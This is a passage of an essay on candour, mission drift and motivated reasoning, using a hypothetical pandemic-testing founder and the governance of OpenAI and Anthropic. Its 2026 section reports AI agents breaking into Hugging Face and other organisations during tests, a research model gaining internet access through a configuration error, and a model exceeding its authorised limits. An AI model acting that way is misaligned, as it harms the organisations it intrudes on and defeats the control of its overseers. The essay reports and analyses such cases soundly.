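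Part of the objection still applies, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer consider that part the heart of Williams's complaint. The governors can't ask the people affected what they think of the plan, so nobody corrects their mistakes. Similarly, a founder who keeps silent about her reason for the extra parts, like one who lies about it, can't ask the investor how to pay for them. He might know a health ministry that would buy them, or an engineer who could make them for $500.

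### Rules a person could announce

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a publicity test for politics. If announcing a principle would make it fail, because everyone affected would resist, then acting on it is unjust. Passing the test doesn't prove that a principle is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce unjust plans and carry them out anyway.

The founder can test each option by imagining that she announced the principle behind it. Few investors would object to "I won't bore investors with my private motives when these make no difference to their money." They would refuse to invest if she announced "I will take investors' money without telling them that I plan to give up 40% of their profit." Silence therefore passes the test only if the extra parts pay for themselves. The misleading answer and the lie fail it too, since she can't announce that she deceives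 people who ask.

Whether the principle passes the test depends largely on how the founder words it, and a clever founder could word almost anything so that it passes. The test also seems to forbid harmless secrets, such as the date of a surprise restaurant inspection. But an inspector can announce that he comes without warning and still keep the date to himself, and most restaurant owners would accept that rule for the sake of clean kitchens.

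Brad Hooker defends a broader version of this idea in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He thinks that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. He points out that if only consequences count, the act that does the most good may also be one that other people should blame and even punish. He was answering de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who had argued that building publicity into the definition of morality avoids the real question of whether a person ought to do something that works only in secret.

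Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) proposes a three-step test that doesn't rely on a definition. Someone tempted to lie should first look for an honest way to get the same result, then weigh the moral reasons on both sides, and finally ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to her excuse. Bok requires that this public include people who see the matter from the side of the deceived, because liars tend to exaggerate the good their lies do and overlook the harm. She also thinks that a democracy can allow some deception, such as unmarked police cars, if citizens have debated the practice and agreed to it beforehand.

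Bok is equally suspicious of clever wording. De Lazari-Radek and Singer take an example from her book, in which a Catholic textbook advises that a nurse whose feverish patient asks for his temperature may say it is normal today, as long as she silently adds "for someone in your condition". The founder could likewise deny that she has a competing goal while silently adding "this year". Few investors would find her answer more acceptable after learning how she had justified it.

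Kant also objected to how deceivers use people. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. The lender can't agree to the borrower's plan because he doesn't know what it is, so he has no chance to refuse. This is worse than the mostly harmless ways people constantly use one another, as when a baker uses his customers to save for a boat and they use him to get bread.

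The investor agreed to exchange his money for a share of a company that makes hospital tests. If the parts the founder adds for her real aim cost him nothing, he gets what he agreed to, and her hopes for humanity are her own business, just as it is a baker's own business if he sells bread to pay for a boat. If those parts cut the investor's profit, she is spending his money on an end that he never accepted. Some people would also refuse to serve certain ends even if they lost no money, like a pacifist who discovers that his factory makes parts for missiles. So the founder should ask herself whether the investor would still have agreed if he had known her aim, considering both his profit and whether he would object to the aim itself.

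| Version of the pitch | Sidgwick | Publicity test | Bok | Using people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reason, own aim stated | Right if it does the most good | Passes | Nothing to excuse | No objection |
| Silence, no cost to the investor | Right if it does the most good | Passes | Little to excuse | Objection only if he would reject the aim |
| Silence, 40% less profit | Right only if it stays secret | Fails | Fails | Serious objection |
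| Misleading answer | Right only if it stays secret | Fails | Fails | Serious objection |
| Lie | Right only if it stays secret | Fails | Fails | Serious objection |

Everyone accepts the open pitch, and almost everyone accepts silence that costs the investor nothing. In practice they also reject the lie, because a follower of Sidgwick who recognizes that emails and lawsuits can expose it will rarely expect it to stay secret. They disagree mainly about a lie that nobody could discover, and founders are seldom in a position to tell one.

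### What different people are owed

A hospital that buys the machine needs to know what it costs and how well it works. The founder's fear of pandemics affects neither, so she doesn't have to mention it. If she also wants the machine to report unusual results to a network that looks for new pathogens, she has to tell the hospital, because it is responsible for its patients' data.

Employees have more at stake. Suppose an engineer turns down a $200,000 salary for $140,000 and some shares, because the founder tells him the shares could be worth a lot. After five years he has given up $300,000 in salary. If the founder always meant to accept 40% less profit, she has misled him about his own pay. He may also want to choose what he spends those years on. Some engineers would be delighted to be helping to prevent pandemics, and might have taken the job for less.

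Investors are entitled to know about anything that affects what they expect to earn. American securities law similarly distinguishes silence from deception. It forbids false statements about facts a reasonable investor would consider important, and half-truths that mislead by leaving something out. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not break the main rule against securities fraud, though other rules require companies to disclose particular facts. The misleading answer about the growing market could therefore get the founder into more trouble than saying nothing.

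A founder can also put her aim in writing. Delaware, where many American companies register, lets a company become a public benefit corporation and name a public purpose in its charter. Directors must then balance that purpose against shareholders' profits. If the founder names pandemic detection, nobody who buys shares can complain later that she spent money on it. She might raise less, or have to sell a larger stake for the same $2 million, because investors would take the cost of the extra parts into account.

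Voters have the strongest claim to be told the real aim, because they can't opt out. An investor can keep his money and an engineer can take another job, but a citizen has to pay for a programme and obey its rules even if he voted against it. Officials therefore owe the public a true account of what a law does, what it costs and why they want it. They can support it for different reasons, as long as each gives his own when asked. But they shouldn't promote a law as a flu measure without mentioning that it also gives the government new quarantine powers.

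Governments can lose a lot of trust by hiding their real aims. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Surgeon General told Americans that masks didn't protect the public. Walker suggests in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* that this may have been a noble lie to save masks for medical staff, and that it further damaged trust in American institutions. Officials may have partly believed what they said, since the evidence on masks was weak at the time. But they could have asked people to leave the masks for medical staff, which would have been honest and probably persuasive.

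### Consequentialists who want to be trusted

Some people who judge acts by their consequences have looked for a way to be trustworthy without giving up that view. In *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a friend who tells you a secret. Sharing it might do some good, but if the correct moral theory recommended sharing it, your friend could have worked that out and would never have told you. Christiano therefore proposes a theory that recommends whichever action has the best consequences if the theory recommends it, which in this case means keeping the secret.

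He later turned this into a rule for everyday decisions. He still picks the action whose consequences he likes best, but when he imagines taking an action, he pretends that his choice causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would take it. The founder can easily apply this by imagining that the investor knew all along how she would behave in the meeting. If the extra parts pay for themselves, the investor would have invested anyway, so her silence is harmless. If they cost him 40% of his profit, he would have offered less or gone elsewhere, so she has to count that against her silence even if he never finds out.

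Christiano also doubts that hiding something well helps much. Suppose one founder's deception has a 50% chance of coming out and another's has a 5% chance. He expects people to react about ten times as strongly to the second, partly because they rarely see how someone behaves when he feels safe. The expected loss is then about the same in both cases. If he is right, an advocate can't make silence worthwhile just by lowering the odds of discovery. The effect must have limits, because an investor can't lose more than all his trust, though other investors who hear the story can lose theirs too.

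Christiano's rule doesn't forbid every lie. He says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. This exception doesn't excuse the founder for lying when the investor asks about her goals, because her refusal would reveal only that she has another goal, which he is entitled to know.

Ben Hoffman finds a more serious weakness in *Taking integrity literally*. If a family in Nazi Germany considers hiding Anne Frank, its neighbours would be horrified to learn that it was willing to. Christiano answers that the family only has to imagine the neighbours knowing that it would act subversively *if* it disagreed strongly enough with those around it. Hoffman replies that the Nazis would have punished that too, because they hated independent thinkers even when those thinkers agreed with them. He concludes that people need their own principles for deciding whose expectations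 deserve any weight. This matters to anyone whose society doesn't share her goal, since she will disappoint some people whatever she does. But the investor is a partner who has done her no harm, so his expectations deserve full weight.

Others doubt that calculated honesty will ever earn much trust. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that people trust a person more if she hates lying than if she avoids it to protect her reputation. In the second case, they know she will lie once she calculates that it is worth it. A consequentialist might therefore do the most good by becoming someone who doesn't make that calculation. Hoffman makes a similar point about the murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding. He thinks it is fine if a lie occurs to you, but you shouldn't train yourself to lie quickly for such a rare case.

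### Playing on other people's weaknesses

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, accused the effective altruism movement in 2017 of being too comfortable with dishonesty. Her evidence was mostly informal remarks by people in prominent organisations. For example, Giving What We Can described its 10% pledge as a serious promise, but Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours compared it to a marriage vow, which people break when a marriage becomes too harmful. He argued that a looser reading would do more good because more people would sign. Constantin conceded that most discussion in the movement was respectful and open to criticism.

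Her argument is stronger than her examples. A movement that excuses deception because of the good it will do could offer the same excuse if it did none, so supporters who accept the excuse can no longer tell whether the movement does any good. She compares this to a stock bubble, in which people buy because the price is high and nobody checks what the company is worth. The founder may be right about pandemics, but an investor who lets her deceive him for humanity's sake has no defence against another founder who is mistaken or dishonest.

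Constantin suggests looking at how a speaker gains from the listener. Someone who tells a neighbour about a good hairdresser gives her information she can use, while someone who makes a subscription hard to cancel profits from the subscriber's forgetfulness. By this standard, the founder's true claim about hospital demand is good news for the investor. The misleading answer, however, works only if he doesn't think to ask a second question.

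In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a more elaborate kind of manipulation, based on what he calls second-guessing arguments. These are arguments for exploiting other people's biases to get a better response than an honest case would. According to one such argument, people who fear a technology should start building it at once, because society needs a long time to prepare for it but will take it seriously only when a large project is under way. Starting early would also leave more time to prepare, because poor tools would slow the project down. In a cruder version, medium-sized disasters are welcome because they frighten people into preventing larger ones.

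Bostrom doesn't endorse these arguments. It seems impossible to predict how a message will affect the public over decades, although he thinks someone might predict the first effects and treat the rest as random. His moral objection is that everyone can use the same tactics. When all sides try to outwit each other, they waste much effort and make it harder for anyone to learn what others really think or to be believed.

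A founder who offers an investor profit isn't second-guessing him, since wanting a return is not a bias. She would be second-guessing him if she opened with frightening pictures of an outbreak because she knew that scared people check figures less carefully.

### Do very high stakes change the answer?

Rules about candour can look petty to someone who fears extinction, because one investor's lost profit is tiny compared with the lives the company might save. If the founder's company lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, not counting future generations.

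Even philosophers who insist on public rules tend to make exceptions for disasters. Hooker lets people break ordinary rules to prevent one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use this exception to argue against him. They imagine an army whose soldiers can follow only the simplest order, to stay at their posts. One clever soldier sees that the defence is hopeless and escapes, and a television crew asks him why he left. If he explains, the other soldiers will start using their own judgement, desert too early and lose the war. He therefore has to lie to prevent a disaster. Hooker's exception seems to permit this lie, and if it covers losing a war, it surely covers human extinction too.

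A founder who is considering lying to an investor has to compare the lie with her best honest alternative. Suppose her honest pitch has a 30% chance of success and the lie would raise it to 50%. If she makes the honest pitch to two investors, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so a second honest pitch helps humanity as much as the lie would. Higher stakes don't change this comparison, because they multiply the value of both options equally. The stakes would matter if she had no other investor to approach, but founders usually do.

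The exception for disasters also covers too much. The clever soldier lies once, in a crisis, but the founder's whole career is an attempt to prevent a disaster, so the same excuse would cover every conversation she has for the next twenty years. People who have misjudged the danger or their ability to reduce it could use the excuse just as easily. Such people are common, and they will feel as certain as she does, especially if they have spent years telling themselves a convenient story.

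People who work on existential risk also depend on being trusted more than most people do, because they warn of dangers that the public can't see. Suppose a serious new danger appears in 10% of years, and honest experts raise the alarm in 90% of those years and, by mistake, in 5% of the safe ones. Two out of three alarms are then correct. Now suppose the experts are willing to exaggerate for a good cause, and raise the alarm in every dangerous year and in half of the safe ones. Only 18% of alarms are then correct, so a sensible government will mostly ignore them, including the true ones, which does more harm when the stakes are higher.

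High stakes justify some secrets. A laboratory that finds out how to make a virus deadlier should keep the method secret, and it can say publicly that it is doing so. High stakes can even justify a lie. Suppose the founder's machines detect a new pathogen, and an official who wants to suppress the news asks whether she has kept a copy of the results. She has no time to find a more honest official, and this one has no right to the answer. Few people would blame her for falsely saying no, although Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer asking where his intended victim is.

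## How the income-earning goal displaces the original one

The founder of the hospital-testing company could tell everyone that she fears pandemics and still end up, fifteen years later, running an ordinary manufacturer of hospital equipment. Mission drift like this can happen without anyone being dishonest, and often without anyone making a decision they would remember.

An organisation that changes its plan because it has found a better method has kept its original goal. Outsiders often can't tell whether the method or the goal has changed, as with SpaceX's switch from Mars to the Moon.

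### Hiring, investors, competition and measurement

Suppose 20 people who all want to prevent pandemics start a company that grows to 640 staff. If 30% of the 620 recruits share the aim and nobody leaves, the 20 founders and the 186 recruits who share it make up 32% of the staff. People who share the aim lose their majority when the company reaches 70 staff. To keep a majority at 640, about 48% of recruits would have had to share the aim, but the best engineer for a job usually isn't the applicant who worries most about pandemics.

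Nobody in this example changes their mind, though in real companies people do. A minority can still run a company if it holds the senior jobs, so the 32% matters most when the staff act as a group or the founders retire.

Growth also takes money. If the founders start with the whole company and each of five funding rounds cuts their share by a fifth, they keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The investors may like the aim, but many of them owe a return to their own clients. They have influence even without a majority, because a company that will soon need more money can't risk disappointing the people who might provide it.

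Competition can move an industry away from its original aim even if no company abandons that aim. Suppose one company spends heavily on the original aim and grows by 20% a year, while a rival spends nothing on it and grows by 30%. If they start at the same size, the rival is 2.2 times as large after ten years. Most of the industry's customers and staff are then with a company that never had the aim.

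Managers also tend to pursue what they can measure. A company can track its revenue every month, but it can't count the pandemics it prevented. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that if an employee has two tasks and the employer rewards only the measurable one, the employee takes time away from the other. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary. If the founder pays bonuses for sales, her staff will sell more machines and spend less time on the parts that detect unknown pathogens.

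### Lending to the poor

Microfinance has a longer record of commercial success and accusations of mission drift than any project to reduce existential risk. In the 1970s, the Bangladeshi economist Muhammad Yunus began making small loans to villagers whom ordinary banks turned away. He wanted to reduce poverty, and interest payments turned out to cover much of the cost. Many nonprofit lenders later became companies to raise more money than donors would give.

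The most famous case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit in 1990. It had about 60,000 borrowers when it became a company in 2000, and more than 600,000 by the end of 2006. Its owners had originally put in about $6 million. In April 2007, they sold 30% of the shares to the public for about $450 million, which valued the company at about $1.5 billion. Richard Rosenberg examined the sale in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007), published by a microfinance research group based at the World Bank.

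Borrowers had paid for much of that gain. They paid about 86% a year in interest before tax, and roughly a quarter of that interest became profit. Even a lender making no profit would have had to charge about 65%, because a $400 loan costs nearly as much to handle as a $4,000 one. Yunus accused Compartamos of becoming the kind of moneylender he had set out to replace. Its founders, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, answered in *A Letter to Our Peers* (2008) that profits had paid for the growth and would attract other lenders, whose competition would bring prices down. Nonprofits and public development bodies had owned about two thirds of the shares, so they received most of the gain.

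A later experiment weakens this defence. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, in *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (2019), had Compartamos charge different interest rates across 80 regions for 29 months. People borrowed so much more at the lower rates that the bank's profit stayed about the same, and competitors didn't respond by cutting their own rates. A bank that wanted to reach poor people would therefore have preferred the lower rates, even though a bank interested only in profit could have chosen either. Compartamos couldn't have known before the experiment that lower rates would be about as profitable.

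Researchers more often measure drift by loan size, because poorer people usually borrow less. By that measure, Compartamos had hardly drifted by 2006, when its average loan was still only about $450. Loan sizes and interest rates also lead to different conclusions across the industry. Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 346 lenders in *Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009). The banks made much larger loans than the nonprofits and lent to fewer women, but the median bank charged about 13% interest after inflation, compared with about 25% at the median nonprofit.

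A lender's average loan can rise for several reasons. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor borrowers, each with a loan of $200. It could add 250 shopkeepers who borrow $1,200 each, and use the profit from them to support the small loans. It could instead replace 200 of the poor borrowers with 200 such shopkeepers. Or the original borrowers' businesses could do well enough that each borrower takes a $400 loan. The average loan rises to $400 in all three cases, but poor people lose out only when the lender replaces them.

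Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz make this objection in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011). Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), followed lenders in many countries over 11 years and found no general rise in average loan size, although loans tended to grow where profits grew. So commercial lenders have not generally abandoned the poor. If Compartamos drifted, it did so by charging the same customers more than it needed to, which nobody could have detected from loan size.

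### OpenAI's three structures

Founders who expect drift can try to lock in the original goal. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, and its founders said they wanted to benefit humanity without having to make a financial return. Donors promised $1 billion but gave only about $130 million.

To raise more money, OpenAI added its for-profit arm in March 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the new business, which capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. An investor who put in $10 million and whose share of the profits came to $3 billion would have kept $1 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

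In November 2023, the board fired Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the board then came under pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. They may have thought the board was wrong, since it never explained its decision in any detail. But although the directors had no duty to make money for anyone and had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, they could not make the dismissal last when so many staff were threatening to follow him.

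In December 2024, OpenAI proposed another change to raise money. It would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. OpenAI said the large investors it needed wanted ordinary shares. Former employees and others objected. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

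The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap, so the investor in the example now keeps his whole $3 billion. In return, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The stake pays off even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had become extremely profitable, but its founders had that outcome in mind when they promised to share the benefits of AI with everyone.

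The foundation still appoints the directors of the business and can dismiss them. Under conditions the attorneys general obtained, the directors also have to consider the mission and ignore shareholders' profits when they decide safety or security questions, and a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began. The purpose in its charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But the law leaves directors a lot of discretion in balancing that purpose against profit. Only shareholders, not the wider public the purpose is meant to benefit, can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company they need shares worth at least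 $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less.

Anthropic therefore added a second safeguard. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares, which pay nothing but let the trustees elect some of the directors. The number they can elect has grown in stages, from one of five at first to four of seven now. The trustees also choose their own successors.

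NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it. They also have no say in daily management. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that another of their directors left in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. The trust's appointees were then three of six directors, no longer a majority, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

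It has never been clear how easily Anthropic's shareholders could get rid of the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that they could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The share structure Anthropic set up for its listing in November 2026 gives more of the power to the founders. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and Anthropic can't dilute it by selling more stock. If they can't agree on how to use it, its votes generally follow those of the public shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust (*Anthropic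 Files Its S-1*). The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This partly answers the problem in the hiring example by giving more votes to the staff who seem least interested in money.

The arrangement protects Anthropic from its investors, but not from its founders, who own large stakes. The trust gains control once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and a board of successful executives might well run Anthropic very competently, but as an ordinary company.

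### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy constrained the company in a different way, by stating what it would do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would have to pause if a model reached one of the policy's capability levels before the protections for it were ready.

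Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Under the new policy, it expects to hold back alone only if it has a significant lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and adds published risk reports, some of which outside experts will review.

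The argument follows from the original reason for founding a careful AI company, which was that somebody would build the technology anyway. A company would also make this argument if competition had displaced its goal. Anthropic already faced rivals and weak regulation when it made the pledge in 2023. Since then, fewer governments and competitors had followed than it had expected, and a pause had become far more expensive than it would have been in 2023, when its revenue was tiny.

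Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, one reader calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive. But a note in version 2.2 of the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger with weaker protections. Most people who heard about the pledge would not have known about this exception. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he credits it with admitting this before it had to break one. Anthropic revised the policy again within six weeks, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

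### Holding back in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some commercially valuable work. Unless they did so only to protect their profits, income had not completely displaced safety at either company.

In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company reported significant costs and delays from the new security rules. The extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

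In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits during tests.

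Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Neither company has put a total cost on these decisions, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what a delay can cost. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. If a pause delays all of that growth by two weeks, the company loses about 6% of a quarter's revenue, or $1 billion. A three-month pause would cost 32%, or $5.4 billion, in the first quarter alone.

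Customers might also leave during a long pause. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would still owe $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could survive a long pause if the people in charge wanted one.

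These pauses are evidence against the cynical view that such companies will always put revenue first, but they are weaker evidence that the original goal is safe. A company that cared only about profit might also stop for two weeks after its product had broken into other people's computers, because it would fear lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, since OpenAI gave up a planned product before it had harmed the public. But a profit-driven company might have done the same, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

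Neither company is known to have acted because its foundation or trust forced it to. Anthropic paused about six months after dropping its pledge, so it didn't need the pledge in order to pause. But a pledge is useful mainly when managers would rather carry on, and in these cases they chose to stop.

### What each lock can withstand

| Lock | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Under competition |
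|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit status (2015) | Its board and the attorneys general | Its board, under their supervision | OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | The nonprofit's board | The board, with investors' agreement | OpenAI dropped it in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's control (2025) | The foundation and the attorneys general | The foundation, under their supervision | No long pause has tested it |
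| Anthropic's public benefit status | Larger shareholders | The board and shareholders, if the founders agree | It permits a costly pause but doesn't require one |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect | Founders and employees together | No known clash with management has tested it |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023) | Anthropic's own board | Anthropic's own board | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |

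The two locks that OpenAI and Anthropic removed, the cap and the pledge, set specific limits on what investors could earn and what the company could do. The remaining locks mostly determine who makes decisions, which doesn't make them stronger. A rule about who elects the directors barely constrains investors or managers until the directors disagree with them. In the one public case of such a disagreement, at OpenAI in 2023, the directors lost.

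Attorneys general are the most independent enforcers because they don't own shares in the company or work for it. They made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control, though they let it remove the profit cap. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that at least one state is willing to go to court, but it could be years before anyone knows what a court would order. Musk's lawsuit over the original structure had already failed.

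Anthropic has no such outside enforcer. On the day of its listing, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, this promise is as strong as the pledge the company dropped nine months earlier. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as promising much less, with Anthropic unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. If Amodei's promise and the prospectus conflict, the founders will decide which to honour.

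None of these locks binds a competitor. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to companies that don't adopt similar ones. A law requiring every leading developer to pause under the same conditions would remove most of that disadvantage. It would also remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

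## How near-term goals distort what people believe

The founder of the hospital-testing company could hire only people who fear pandemics, keep all the shares herself, and still end up selling machines that do nothing to prevent one. This would happen if she convinced herself that the machines hospitals want to buy are also the ones needed to prevent pandemics. Her goal would be unchanged, but her background beliefs, meaning the beliefs about the world she uses to judge her plan, would have changed to suit the business.

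She began with an open mind about most of them. If early detection had looked hopeless, she could have stayed at her university and worked on vaccines. Fifteen years later, 640 salaries and her reputation depend on early detection being worthwhile. People who want a particular answer tend to weigh the evidence in its favor, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

### Ten findings

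Suppose the parts that detect unknown pathogens add $2,000 to the cost of each machine, and hospitals won't pay for them. An engineer designs a $200 version, and the founder needs to know whether it would detect a new pathogen early enough to matter. She starts by giving this a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1.

Ten findings come in over the next few years. Five are good news that should each double the odds, and five are bad news that should each halve them. A fair reader multiplies the odds by 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, so she ends at 50%, where she started.

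The founder accepts the good news and looks for mistakes in the bad. In one test the samples were old, and in another the technician had never used the machine before. She still counts each piece of bad news, but as a factor of 1/√2, or about 0.71, instead of the correct 1/2, so it takes two pieces of bad news to cancel one piece of good news. Her odds come to 2⁵ × (1/√2)⁵, or about 5.7 to 1, which is a probability of 85%.

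More evidence doesn't help her. After ten good findings and ten bad ones, a fair reader would still be at 50%, and the founder would be at 97%. She can even move in the wrong direction, rising to 67% after four good findings and six bad ones, when a fair reader would drop to 20%.

She can also make mistakes before she sees a finding, by choosing which tests to run, and afterwards, by listening to people who repeat what she likes to hear. Each row of the table adds one more mistake to the row above.

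| What the founder does | Odds | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all ten findings fully | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Counts bad news at half strength | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| Never sees two of the five bad findings | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Counts two good findings twice because her staff repeat them | 45 to 1 | 98% |

If she had decided at the start to use the cheap parts only if she was at least 70% sure of them, she would now use them with a clear conscience. She also repeats the good news to investors, hospitals and recruits, which probably makes her even more confident.

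### Choosing what to look at

A biased search is hard to detect because every report the founder reads may be accurate. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, gave some participants a reason to judge their own test performance accurately, and others a reason to convince a group that they had done well. Participants who had to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could look for information about it, they searched in a way that brought them more good news.

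Something similar seems to happen in wage negotiations. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. The unions tended to name better-paid ones. But the economist David Autor objects in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), that a negotiator might name a convenient district as a tactic, without believing it is the best comparison. Ruling this out takes an experiment that gives people a reason to say what they really think.

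### Taking a side before reading the case

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues ran such an experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each guessed how much a real judge had awarded, and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and both lost money for every five minutes they took.

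Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the case and half afterwards. Pairs who learned their roles first made guesses about the judge that were much further apart, and 28% of them failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The likely reason, according to Autor, is that people find it easier to read new information in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they have already made. The founder is like the participants who learned their roles first, because she chose her side years before the ten findings came in.

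Being assigned a side can bias even law students, who are trained to argue either side. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to play the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a judge in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win. About 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less. One group had held theirs for five days and was no more biased, although that comparison wasn't randomised.

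*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which students were each assigned a side. They made their predictions after the argument was over and believed that the judge had already decided, so they had nothing left to win. Their own verdicts still leaned towards their assigned side. So people can become biased without a salary or career at stake, although these may well make the bias worse.

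### Believing the pitch

In Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017), 288 participants took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could win €3 in a scheme that rewarded honest answers.

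The true average had to be 50%. Participants who knew about the interviews gave an average of 62.0%, and the others gave 57.8%. A repeat with 400 people found a gap of about 5 points. Those who knew about the interviews had started to believe their pitch before making it, even though believing it could cost them money. The gap was larger among those who thought confidence helps people persuade others, which suggests they became overconfident because it was useful.

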